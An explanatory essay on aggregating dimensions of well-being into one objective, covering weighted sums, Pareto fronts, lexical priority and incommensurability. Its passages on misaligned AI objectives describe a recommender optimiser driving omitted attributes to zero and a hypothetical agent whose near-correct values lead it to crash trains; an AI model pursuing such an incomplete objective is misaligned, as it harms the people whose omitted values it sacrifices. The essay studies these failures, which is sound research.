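# Combining several dimensions of well-being into one objective: weights, minimum levels and limits on trade-offs

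## Several dimensions of well-being and one decision

Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person. It seems to depend on several things, called *dimensions*, such as health and close relationships, and a life can go well on one dimension while going badly on another. Governments, statisticians and engineers who want to promote well-being often have to combine scores on several dimensions into one ranking or number. The rule they use determines how much of one good can make up for a lack of another. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all worked on this problem, often under different names.

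### What makes a life go well

Philosophers use the word "well-being" only for what is good for someone in itself, not as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* groups theories of well-being into three families.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity, so everything good in a life is measured as an amount of one thing.

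Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they desire. More careful versions give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or count what the person would want if fully informed. Economists favoured these theories because they could observe people's choices, though not their pleasure, and could use those choices to construct a ranking of each person's preferences.

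Objective list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people. On most versions of the theory, these things benefit even people who neither enjoy nor want them.

Only list theories start out with several dimensions, though the distinction is not sharp. For a hedonist, health and friendship matter as sources of pleasure, so how much health is worth how much friendship is in principle a factual question about how much pleasure each brings. A desire theorist can say the same with desires in place of pleasures. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that hedonism and desire theories are themselves a kind of list, and John Stuart Mill's hedonism adds a second dimension by ranking some pleasures above any amount of others.

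The capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pioneered and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, has many dimensions by design. It describes a life by its *functionings*, the things a person actually does and is (well nourished, educated, married), and by *capabilities*, the functionings that are really open to that person. Nussbaum defends a list of ten central capabilities, while Sen refuses to fix a list and leaves the selection to public reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a poor single parent who may be able to hold a job that feeds the family, or to stay home and look after the children, but not both. A scheme that scores each opportunity separately would count both as available, so it needs to assess which opportunities the person can have together.

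Material security is an awkward dimension to include because wealth is the standard example of something valuable only as a means, as Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) notes. A purist would leave it off the list. Counting it also risks counting some benefits twice, once as money and again as the health that the money bought. Most people who build indices include it anyway. *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) lists income, health, education and employment as standard dimensions, with income standing for command over resources. Material security is a dimension here on the same practical grounds.

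### Why anyone wants a single number

Someone choosing between two flats can look at both and decide. But a statistician comparing the lives of millions of people, or a government that has to apply the same standard to every case, needs a rule for ranking lists of scores. Decancq and Lugo call this the indexing problem, which is to find a function *I* that maps a list of achievements (x₁, x₂, …, xₘ), one per dimension, to a single number *I*(x) by which lives can be ranked.

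A rule for combining the scores is even more important when a computer program searches for the best option. Such a program typically makes a change and keeps it if the objective goes up. If a change raises the health score but lowers the relationships score, the program can't determine whether the objective went up until somebody supplies a rule for combining the two. Any rule that turns the list of scores into one number to maximise is a *scalarisation*. The simplest is the *weighted sum*, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. If the weights are equal and add up to one, the weighted sum is the ordinary mean.

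Decancq and Lugo describe an approach in which the researcher accepts a wide range of weights instead of choosing one set, and ranks one life above another only where the acceptable weights agree. This leaves some pairs of lives unranked. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) raise a different worry in *Positive Alignment*, a paper that asks AI developers to aim at human flourishing as well as at preventing harm. They argue that systems that treat well-being "as a single objective to maximize" risk paternalism, because people ought to shape their own lives. Their objection is about who sets the target, so it would apply even to a perfect formula.

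### Three options

Suppose one person faces three possible futures, each scored from 0 to 100 on health, relationships and material security. Option A might be a very well-paid job far from friends and family. Option B is middling on all three dimensions. Option C is a compromise that leans towards health and material security.

| Option | Health | Relationships | Material security | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
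|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 90 | **66.7** | 54.5 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | **60** |
| C | 80 | 45 | 70 | 65 | **63.2** | 45 |

The geometric mean here is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, and a very low score lowers it sharply. Each of the three rules has a different winner, and since nobody disputes the scores, the disagreement is only about how to combine them.

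Some comparisons need no such rule. One option *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good in every dimension and better in at least one. A fourth option D, with scores of 55, 40 and 55, could be ruled out because B and C both score higher in all three dimensions. None of A, B and C dominates another, because A has the best health and the worst relationships, B has the reverse, and C lies between them on both. The *Pareto front* is the set of options that no available option dominates, which here is A, B and C.

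Every scalarisation whose total rises whenever one score rises and none falls chooses from the front. The lowest-score rule narrowly fails this condition because it gives the same total to (60, 60, 60) and (60, 90, 90), although the latter dominates. *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming* calls an option *weakly* Pareto-optimal if no alternative is strictly better in every dimension. The option (60, 60, 60) meets this weaker condition even when (60, 90, 90) is available.

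Choosing within the front means accepting less of something. The *exchange rate* between two dimensions is how much of one makes up for losing a unit of the other with the total unchanged. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution, and for a smooth index *I* the value of one unit of dimension 1, in units of dimension 2, is

(∂*I*/∂x₁) ÷ (∂*I*/∂x₂).

Under the ordinary mean this is always 1. Moving from A to C loses 10 points of health and 20 of security but gains 25 of relationships, so the total falls by 5 points and A stays ahead. A's relationships score is only 20, but this does not make gains in relationships count for more. A rule allows *compensation* when a high score in one dimension can make up for a low score in another, as it does here.

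Even an exchange rate of one point for one point depends on how each scale defines a point. If the health scale had used a stricter standard that halved every health score, A and C would tie under the ordinary mean, at 51.7 each. A choice of units can therefore have the same effect as a choice of weights, and it is much easier to overlook.

### What "collapsing" the dimensions can mean

Critics of single-number measures of well-being often complain that these measures collapse the dimensions of a life into one. They use "collapse" for at least three separate complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

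The mildest is about *lost information*. C has an ordinary mean of 65, and so does a life with scores of 100, 95 and 0. Someone who sees only the 65 cannot tell which life it describes. This happens under every scalarisation, since many lists of scores must share each total. Publishing the scores next to the total easily fixes this, and the total can still be used for ranking.

Publishing the scores does not answer the objection to *unlimited compensation*, which is that some losses should not be offset by gains elsewhere, at least not at a constant rate. The ordinary mean treats C and (100, 95, 0) as equally good even when the zero is published. A single number does not require constant rates, however. The lowest-score rule also produces one number, and under it no gain in the other scores makes up for a drop in the lowest. Decancq and Lugo place both rules in one family of averages, with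 a fixed exchange rate between dimensions under the ordinary mean and no substitution under the lowest score.

The third complaint is about *extreme outcomes*. A powerful optimiser may push one dimension as high as it will go and let another fall to the bottom. This risk depends on the search and the available options as well as on the formula. If the only options are A, B and C, choosing by the ordinary mean leads at worst to a relationships score of 20. An optimiser that can construct new options may find far worse ones.

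*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute means less of some other. The first theorem shows that if the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it a little would free resources. Spending them on an included attribute would raise the objective, so the optimisation would not have settled.

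Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best feasible state sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero, it raises those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the others at zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1. In their simulation, true value rises at first and then falls, whichever pair of attributes the objective contains.

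Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the first theorem does not by itself prove that the result is bad. Proving that requires a further condition on whether gains in some attributes can compensate for losses in another. Roughly, if no feasible gains in some attributes can keep total value up while another attribute falls without limit, then optimizing an incomplete objective will push value below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

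Including every dimension of well-being in an objective may not be enough to make it safe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which an objective can respond to every attribute that people care about and still be catastrophic, meaning that ever stronger optimisation takes human value to its minimum. Its simplest illustration, from a separate model in which the objective only has to match human values in most states of the world, is a railway junction with two switches and therefore four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. An agent that assigns the same values to the first three but values the collision at 1.0 is right about three quarters of the possible states, yet it will crash the trains. These results show that a disastrous objective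 can pass a test of similarity to human values. They don't show that a real training process would tend to produce one.

Even a complete and accurate list of dimensions can still produce lopsided results. If a point of health costs slightly less than a point of relationships, the ordinary mean is highest when a fixed budget is spent only on health until that score can't rise any further.

### One life and many lives

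A, B and C are possible futures for one person, who would both lose relationships and enjoy the money. Weighing one person's loss against another's gain also raises questions of fairness, and a rule that suits one kind of trade-off may not suit the other.

Some philosophers doubt that even the single-life version makes sense. T. M. Scanlon argued that a usable notion of well-being would need a "sphere of compensation", a setting in which people can properly say that they give up one good for a gain in their life as a whole. He denied that there is one, saying that giving up comfort now for health later feels like a sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being replies that giving blood feels like a sacrifice, while going to the dentist feels like weighing present pain against future pain. It adds that people do weigh different goods against each other when they consider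 a highly paid job far from their friends. The reply seems right, but it doesn't show whether people make such trade-offs at a constant rate or would refuse them beyond some point.

People also confuse the two kinds of combining in statistics, where the order of the steps matters. Suppose one society has two people, one scoring 90 on health and 10 on relationships, and the other scoring 10 and 90. In a second society, both people score 50 on both dimensions. Averaging each dimension across people gives 50 and 50 in both societies, so nothing calculated from those averages can distinguish them. Combining the dimensions within each life first, with the geometric mean, gives each person 30 in the first society and 50 in the second. Anyone who thinks imbalance within a life is bad has to measure it before averaging across people, which requires data on all the dimensions for the same individuals.

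## The weighted sum: what it assumes and where it fails

Once they have data on every dimension for the same person, most builders of well-being indices combine the dimensions with a weighted sum. Critics object to the weighted sum for several reasons, but some of these apply only to its most basic version.

### From raw indicators to a total

Building a weighted sum takes four steps. The first is to choose an indicator for each dimension, such as life expectancy for health and annual income for material security. A dimension without an indicator in effect gets a weight of zero. Nobody can add years to dollars, so the second step is to rescale the indicators to common units. A common method fixes a lower and an upper bound for each indicator and measures how far along that range a person is:

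I(x) = (x − lower bound) ÷ (upper bound − lower bound).

Other methods divide each indicator by its median in the population, or count standard deviations from the mean. The third step is to set the weights, and the fourth is to multiply and add:

W = w₁I₁(x₁) + w₂I₂(x₂) + … + wₘIₘ(xₘ).

The choice of bounds affects the exchange rates, just as the choice of units did for options A and C. Suppose Carol can expect to live 80 years on $20,000 a year, while Dan can expect 70 years on $35,000. Life expectancy and income each have a weight of one half. The bounds for life expectancy are 40 and 90 years. The lower bound for income is zero, and only its upper bound varies.

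| Upper bound for income | Carol's total | Dan's total | Income worth one year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.60 | **0.65** | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | **0.50** | 0.475 | $2,000 |

With the higher bound, each dollar is a smaller share of the income range, so a year of life is worth twice as many dollars and Carol now ranks above Dan. In general, a year of life is worth (weight on life ÷ weight on income) × (income range ÷ life range) dollars.

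Decancq and Lugo (2008), in *Setting Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-being and Deprivation*, give an example in which a change in other people's circumstances reverses the ranking of two people. Ann has a life expectancy of 90 years and an income of $1,000, and Bob has 50 years and $2,000. The index divides each figure by the population median and weights the two dimensions equally. With medians of 80 years and $2,500, Ann scores 0.76 and Bob 0.71. If the rest of society becomes poorer and sicker, so that the medians fall to 60 years and $1,000, Ann scores 1.25 and Bob 1.42, even though their own life expectancies and incomes haven't changed.

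### Setting the weights

Decancq and Lugo compare six ways of setting weights. For each, they ask whether the weights are explicit enough for the public to examine, whether whoever set them considered the trade-offs they imply, and whether the weights respect people's own preferences.

| Method | Where the weights come from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Every dimension gets the same weight | The implied exchange rates may be unreasonable |
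| Frequency-based | The share of people who are deprived on each dimension | It is unclear why that share should set the exchange rate |
| Most favourable | Each person gets the weights that make their own total highest | Totals are hard to compare between people |
| Statistical | Correlations among the indicators | Some weights can come out negative |
| Regression-based | How well each dimension predicts a separate measure, such as life satisfaction | A good enough separate measure would make the index unnecessary |
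| Normative | The judgements of citizens, experts or policy makers | Some people's values decide how others' lives score |

Equal weights are the most popular choice, often because researchers feel they have no basis for choosing anything else. But Decancq and Lugo point out that equal weights imply particular exchange rates between dimensions, as any weights do, so they are not neutral. Chowdhury and Squire, whom they quote, call equal weighting "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong".

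Frequency-based methods differ even on whether a rarer problem should get more or less weight. Some researchers give a rare deprivation more weight because they argue that people feel a hardship more when few others share it. Others give less weight to a risk that threatens fewer people. Statistical methods can produce worse errors. When Decancq and Lugo applied principal component analysis, a standard technique for summarising correlated data, to Ann and Bob, it gave income a weight of 0.71 and health a weight of −0.71, so a longer life would have lowered a person's score.

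In their survey of weighting methods, Decancq and Lugo conclude that statistical methods are useful for combining several indicators of one dimension, and that normative methods are better for weighing one dimension against another. In the 2010 revision, which covers eight methods, they explain the problem with statistical weights by citing David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The way health and income are distributed can't determine how much income a given improvement in health is worth. Normative weights avoid this problem but raise the question of whose values to use, which is one reason some researchers survey the people whose lives the index describes.

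But a survey has to ask the right question, because someone who says that health is "twice as important" as income has not said whether a year of life is worth $1,000 or $2,000. A weight alone doesn't settle that either, as Carol and Dan show. Decancq and Lugo's test seems the right one. They work out the exchange rates that a set of weights implies and ask whether those rates are reasonable.

The choice of weights can greatly change a ranking. In a 1987 study of the quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas, which Decancq and Lugo cite, Becker and colleagues found that changing only the weights could put any of 134 areas first and any of 150 last. Fifty-nine areas could come either first or last.

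### When addition works

Decision theorists have worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for a sum to represent them. These conditions don't require the dimensions to be similar, so even health and friendship can be added if the person's preferences meet them.

The central condition is *mutual preferential independence*, which requires that trade-offs within any group of dimensions not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose two options offer the same material security, but one scores 60 for health and 40 for relationships, and the other scores 40 for health and 60 for relationships. Someone whose preferences meet the condition will rank them the same way whether that security is high or low.

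Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state the standard theorem. With three or more dimensions, preferences are mutually preferentially independent if and only if a function of this form represents them:

v(x₁, …, xₘ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₘ(xₘ).

Each vᵢ depends on only one dimension and already includes any weight. For the theorem, Smith and Dyer cite the economist Gerard Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) and a 1976 textbook by the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

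One half of the theorem is easy to check. If two options have the same material security, it adds the same amount to both totals, so it can't affect which one ranks higher. The other half is more surprising, because it derives a sum from a condition that doesn't mention addition. It also requires, roughly, that the person can rank all the options consistently, that every dimension matters, and that the scales are fine enough for a change in one dimension to exactly offset a change in another, which is called solvability. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that solvability need not hold in every dimension, which helps with a dimension such as employment that may have only two levels.

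With only two dimensions, independence requires little more than that a higher score on one dimension is better whatever the other score is. The theorem therefore needs an additional condition on trade-offs.

Real preferences may well violate independence. A rich person who falls ill can hire a nurse, while a poor person may depend on friends. The poor person might therefore choose 40 for health and 60 for relationships, and the rich person the reverse. If one person's preferences would change this way with their wealth, no sum over these three dimensions can represent them. An index builder can sometimes solve the problem by redefining the dimensions, for example by scoring access to care separately from friendship.

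Even when independence holds, the theorem guarantees only that *some* functions v₁, …, vₘ make addition correct. Adding the original scores may still be wrong. Smith and Dyer illustrate this with a person who values a life by multiplying three terms: quality of health *q*, the square root of the number of years *l*, and a term for consumption. These preferences satisfy independence, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But if an analyst simply asks for the halfway point between a health quality of 0.2 and one of 1, the person will probably say 0.6. The halfway point that makes addition correct is about 0.45. To find it, the analyst has to ask how many years of life the person would give up for each improvement in health.

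An analyst who skips those questions can rank lives wrongly. For example, one life lasts 32 years at a health quality of 0.6, and another lasts 8 years in perfect health, with the same consumption. Under the person's own rule, *q* × √*l*, the longer life scores 3.39 and the shorter one 2.83. If the analyst instead rescales *q* and √*l* to run from 0 to 1, with a maximum of 50 years, and adds them with equal weights, the ranking reverses. The longer life then scores 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 and the shorter one 1 + 0.4 = 1.4.

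The error arises because better health is worth more to this person when they have more years to enjoy it. Smith and Dyer therefore recommend also checking whether the benefit of improving one dimension depends on the levels of the others. According to them, almost no one asks the careful trade-off questions in practice. Analysts usually rate each dimension separately and assume, often without saying so, that the ratings can be added together.

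### Averages that are sums in disguise

Because the theorem allows each score to go through a transformation first, the class of sums is much larger than it looks. The geometric mean, for example, multiplies the scores together, but its logarithm is the ordinary mean of the logarithms of the scores:

ln (x₁x₂x₃)^(1/3) = (ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃) ÷ 3.

A larger number has a larger logarithm, so maximising the geometric mean and maximising the sum of logarithms pick the same option. Among the three futures described earlier, the logarithms add up to 12.00 for A (90, 20, 90), 12.28 for B (60, 60, 60) and 12.44 for C (80, 45, 70), so C ranks first, as it did under the geometric mean. Every power mean, a family of averages with one adjustable exponent, can likewise be replaced by a sum of transformed scores, except at the extremes of the exponent.

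The lowest-score rule is one of those extremes, and it isn't a sum. If security is 100, the rule ranks scores of 60 and 50 on health and relationships above scores of 40 and 70. If security is 10, it ranks them equally because the lowest score is 10 either way. The ranking depends on a score that both options share, which violates independence.

Someone who objects to "adding up a life" may therefore be objecting to straight-line scoring or to independence, and a transformation can fix only the first problem.

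### Constant rates and unlimited compensation

Decancq and Lugo argue that a constant exchange rate is hard to accept for health, since the money needed to make up for a lost year of life should differ between a young person and someone near the end of a normal lifespan. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) gives a case where a constant rate does make sense, in which each objective is a resource that people can buy or sell on an open market. Someone with too much copper and too little wheat can sell one and buy the other, so only the total value matters. This reasoning doesn't apply to close friendship, which has no such market.

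This objection applies only to sums of untransformed scores. If the sum uses logarithms of the scores with equal weights, the number of health points that one point of relationships is worth equals the health score divided by the relationships score. That is 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5 points, in option A and one point in option B.

*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) describes the weighted sum as "fully compensatory". Transforming the scores before adding them only partly addresses the worry about compensation. With logarithms and equal weights, doubling the health score still makes up for halving the relationships score, however low relationships already are. Each further halving takes more health points to offset, and if scores stop at 100, health eventually can't rise enough. If any score is exactly zero, the geometric mean is also zero, so the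 index ignores every other part of the person's life, which Decancq and Lugo count as a serious drawback.

A sum can also limit compensation at higher levels. If the function for health levels off so that health adds at most 10 to the total, no improvement in health will offset a loss of relationships that subtracts 12. So someone who thinks friendship is worth more than any gain in health above a certain point can still use a sum.

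### Corner solutions

Constant rates are especially troublesome when someone maximises the total. Suppose a person has ten free hours, and each hour of work always adds 3 points of material security while each hour with friends always adds 2 points of relationships. With equal weights, *f* hours with friends and 10 − *f* hours of work give a total of

3(10 − f) + 2f = 30 − f.

Every hour moved from work to friends lowers the total by one point, so the best plan is ten hours of work and no time with friends. Mathematicians call this a *corner solution* because it lies at an extreme of what is possible. The best plan would be the same if an hour with friends added 2.99 points, but then a tiny error in measuring either activity could switch the plan to the other extreme.

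Transforming the scores before adding them changes this. Adding the square roots of the two scores gives six hours of work and four with friends. Adding their logarithms gives five hours of each, regardless of how many points an hour of either earns. The choice of transformation therefore determines much of the balance between dimensions that people usually expect the weights to determine.

The corner also depends on the tenth hour of work being as productive as the first. If work added 3 points an hour for six hours and only 1 point an hour after that, even maximizing the ordinary sum would leave four hours for friends. Diminishing returns are common, so maximizing the sum often gives a sensible result. But the balance then comes from the circumstances, so it can disappear if a new technology or a better-paid job removes the diminishing returns.

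### Options that no weights select

Someone who dislikes the result of a weighted sum can sometimes change it by adjusting the weights, but some good options can't win under any weights. A, B and C can each win, depending on how much weight relationships get. A wins when relationships have less than 37.5 percent of the weight, C wins between 37.5 and 50 percent, and B wins above that. These thresholds assume that health and security split the remaining weight equally.

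Consider three options with scores for health and relationships: X (90, 20), Y (20, 90) and Z (50, 50). None dominates another. With a weight of *w* on health and 1 − *w* on relationships, the totals are

X: 20 + 70w,  Y: 90 − 70w,  Z: 50.

X has a higher total than Z whenever *w* is above 3/7, and Y does whenever *w* is below 4/7. Every possible weight falls in at least one of these ranges, so Z never has the highest total. This is because the midpoint of X and Y, (55, 55), is higher than Z in both dimensions, so its total is higher than Z's under any non-negative weights that aren't both zero. The midpoint's total is also the average of X's and Y's totals, so at least one of those must be as large as the midpoint's and therefore higher than Z's.

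*ParetoChat* (2026), which traces the weighted-sum method to Zadeh in 1963, calls undominated points like Z *unsupported* because no weighted sum can find them. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the general result that an option that wins under positive weights is always on the Pareto front, but the reverse holds, in a slightly weaker form, only under a convexity condition. Roughly, the condition is that for any two available options, every point on the straight line between them, or something at least as good, is also available. X, Y and Z fail this condition because neither (55, 55) nor anything better is available. An analyst who tried to map the Pareto front by testing thousands of different weights would find only X and Y and might never learn that Z exists.

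This is a problem only for people who would choose Z. Someone who thinks a point of health is always worth one point of relationships has no reason to want Z, since X and Y each total 110 and Z only 100. But many people would prefer Z's balance, and they can still use a sum if they add the square roots of the scores instead. These total 13.96 for X and for Y and 14.14 for Z, so Z ranks first. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* notes that such transformations can change which options are reachable, but add parameters that somebody has to choose. Other optimisation methods can select Z without transforming the scores.

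### Mixing the extremes

A defender of the plain weighted sum could reply that Z is unnecessary, because flipping a coin between X and Y gives an average of (55, 55). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) supports this reply by showing that a lottery between two policies, or rules for acting, has an expected return equal to the weighted average of their returns. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that when such lotteries are allowed, the policies that win under some weighted sum are enough to build the whole Pareto front. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) extends this result to every increasing utility function, including non-linear ones. Without randomness, a planner who wants to serve every such function also has to find the unsupported options.

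These results concern average scores. A person who flips the coin will get either (90, 20) or (20, 90), not the average of (55, 55). The geometric mean of the average scores is 55, which is higher than Z's 50. But the geometric mean of each possible outcome is about 42, so someone who cares about balance within the life they will live should prefer Z. The lottery answers the objection for a machine that repeats a task thousands of times, where only the averages may matter, but not for a person making one irreversible choice between careers.

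Alternating between X and Y over time is often more attractive than a lottery, because the same person gets both. Working hard from Monday to Thursday and seeing friends from Friday to Sunday may be a good life. If so, the list of options should have included the mixed week. Longer cycles are riskier, since ten years of neglect may leave no friends to return to. The argument for alternating assumes that the scores in one period don't depend on what happened in the previous one, which is clearly untrue of relationships.

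*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* points out that with a non-linear scalarisation, the best policy may also depend on history. Someone who has had several years like X may have more reason to choose Y next, even if their options haven't changed.

### Weights that the public can see

A supporter of weighted sums can accept these limits and still value having explicit weights. Anand and Sen (1997, quoted by Decancq and Lugo) argued that any choice of weights should be open to public debate, and that the judgements behind it should therefore be as clear as possible. A minister who says that one city needs help more than another is also weighing health against income, but nobody can check how. With a published formula, an opponent can identify the weight they disagree with, change it and see whether the ranking changes.

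The argument is strong, but publishing the weights isn't enough. Carol and Dan's index had weights of one half under both sets of bounds, and a reader who saw only the weights would not know that the value of a year of life had doubled. The builders would also need to publish the exchange rates in ordinary units, such as dollars per year of life. If they transform the scores with logarithms or square roots, they would need to give the rates at several levels of income and health, because the rates vary. Decancq and Lugo also recommend recalculating the ranking with other weights, so that readers can see which results depend on the builders' choice.

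## Why some goods in a life might not be exchangeable

An index builder who publishes an exchange rate between years of life and dollars assumes that such a rate exists. Many philosophers doubt this for at least some of the goods in a life. They often call such goods "incommensurable", meaning that they lack a common measure. But Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, points out that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". People who reject exchange rates make at least four different claims, and each supports a different way of combining dimensions.

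| Claim | What it means | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurability | Two goods share no common unit | Publishing the scores separately, or any ranking that doesn't treat the goods as amounts of one thing |
| Incomparability | Two options cannot be ranked | A *partial ordering*, which leaves some pairs of options unranked |
| Superiority | Some amount of one good outranks any amount of another | *Lexical priority*, in which any gain in the first dimension outranks every gain in the second, or a cap on what the lesser good can add |
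| Holism | What a good adds depends on what else the life contains | An average that penalises imbalance, or a rule in which dimensions interact |

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, someone who thinks no amount of money could make up for losing every friend ranks friendship above money, so for that person the two are comparable.

### Goods without a common unit

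In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) holds that the central capabilities differ in quality as well as quantity, and that they cannot be reduced to a single numerical scale without distortion. She adds that promoting a capability requires understanding what is specific to it. For example, a government that treated poor schooling only as lost income might send cheques to families when it should build schools.

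The legal philosopher John Finnis lists several basic goods, including life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience and friendship. He argues that none of them is just a form of another or a means to another, and that each can seem the most important when a person concentrates on it. A scholar may reasonably give knowledge the largest place in their own life, but this doesn't show that knowledge is worth more than friendship. Finnis concludes that it makes no sense to look for the option with the greatest total good, and that nobody should choose to damage one basic good for the sake of another.

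Critics reply that a pluralist who ranks lives already uses some rule of exchange. Suppose someone says that health and friendship have no common unit, but also that option C (80, 45, 70) is a better life than option A (90, 20, 90). They have accepted that C's better relationships make up for its lower health and security. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) cites a theorem that generalizes this point. If a person can rank all the options consistently, and the options fall into a countable number of groups whose members are equally good, then every option can be given a number so that better options get higher numbers. Options with whole-number scores always meet the second condition.

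The critics are right that such a pluralist has a scalarisation, but a scalarisation doesn't have to make goods exchangeable. If health and relationships both have whole-number scores from 0 to 100, a ranking can use the total

101 × health + relationships.

Suppose each point of health adds 101 to a weighted sum, while relationships can add at most 100 in total. No gain in relationships can then make up for the loss of one point of health, even though both count towards the same sum. The lack of a common unit is therefore a poor reason to reject a single number, though it is a better reason to reject the idea that two lives with the same total contain the same amount of some one thing.

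### Options that cannot be ranked

A pluralist can also refuse to rank some pairs of lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains Joseph Raz's well-known argument for doing so, which Chang named the *small-improvement argument*. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. But it doesn't seem to be, so the original careers can't be equally good either.

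No scalarisation can represent this judgement, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. If both careers score 65, the improved legal career scores slightly more than 65 and so ranks above the musical one.

Not everyone accepts Raz's conclusion. Some philosophers think one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and people just don't know enough to tell. Others think the problem is vagueness. "At least as good as" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does even when someone has counted every hair. John Broome argues that this kind of vagueness rules out incomparability, but critics have found many counterexamples to a principle his argument depends on.

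Chang herself replies that the two careers may be *on a par*. On her view, two things can compare in ways other than better, worse or equal. She asks who was more creative, Mozart or Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are so different that calling them equal seems wrong. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that one small difference in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

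Whether the careers are incomparable or on a par matters for a theory of choice. Chang holds that only a positive comparison can justify a choice, so a person could justify choosing either career if they are on a par but neither if they are incomparable. Under Sen's less demanding rule, a person can choose any option that isn't worse than another. The distinction matters much less to someone building an index. Whether the two careers are incomparable, on a par or a vague case, the builder shouldn't rank one above the other and can leave the pair unranked, as Sen's partial rankings do.

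Leaving pairs unranked can leave a person worse off after a series of choices. Suppose the clarinettist is offered a legal career slightly worse than the original one. It is not worse than her musical career, so she takes it. She is then offered a slightly worse musical career and takes that too. Each choice seemed permissible, but she now has a worse version of the career she started with, and might pay to get the first one back. Broome answers that choosing law over music also means choosing it over worse careers in music, so she can't take the last offer unless she disowns her earlier choice. Others reply that a career only succeeds if a person sticks with it, which is a reason not to keep switching.

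Raz also argues that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. Most people would find it insulting to be offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz doesn't say that companionship is worth more than money, since then anyone who took the offer would be acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on the social conventions a person has joined. The argument also seems to have little force against public comparisons, because a government dividing its budget between income support and services for lonely people isn't asking anyone to give up a relationship for money.

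### Goods that outrank any amount of another

John Stuart Mill's higher pleasures are the classic example of superiority. Under his test, one pleasure is superior in quality to another if people who know both well would not give it up for any quantity of the other "which their nature is capable of". A human being can have only so much of any pleasure, so a large but finite weight on the higher pleasure could satisfy this test. W. D. Ross, a moral philosopher writing in 1930, did not limit the quantity when he said it was likely that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue".

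James Griffin distinguished two ways in which goods might not be exchangeable. One good *trumps* another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. Two goods are *discontinuous* if a large enough amount of one is worth more than any amount of the other. Griffin found it plausible that fifty years at a very high level of well-being, with satisfying relationships and real accomplishments, are worth more than any number of years barely worth living. Derek Parfit similarly preferred a "Century of Ecstasy" to a "Drab Eternity" in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes.

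Arrhenius and Rabinowicz turn Griffin's distinction into two definitions:

- *Strong superiority*: one unit of the first good is better than any number of units of the second.
- *Weak superiority*: some number of units of the first good is better than any number of units of the second.

They also describe superiority between dimensions. Starting from a given life, one dimension is superior to another if any improvement in the first is better than any change in the second. If this is true from every starting point, the first dimension has lexical priority.

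Lexical priority can produce very lopsided results. If health comes first, A wins of the three options because its health score of 90 is the highest, and it would still win if its relationships score were zero. Griffin also considered a milder form of discontinuity, in which one good outranks any further amount of a second good, but only once a person has enough of the second. This resembles a *floor*, a minimum level that must be met before gains elsewhere count.

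Lexical priority for health is hard to reconcile with how people behave. They drive across town for a good meal, though every trip carries a small risk of injury. If any gain in health outranked every other gain, even a one-in-a-billion risk of injury would outweigh the meal.

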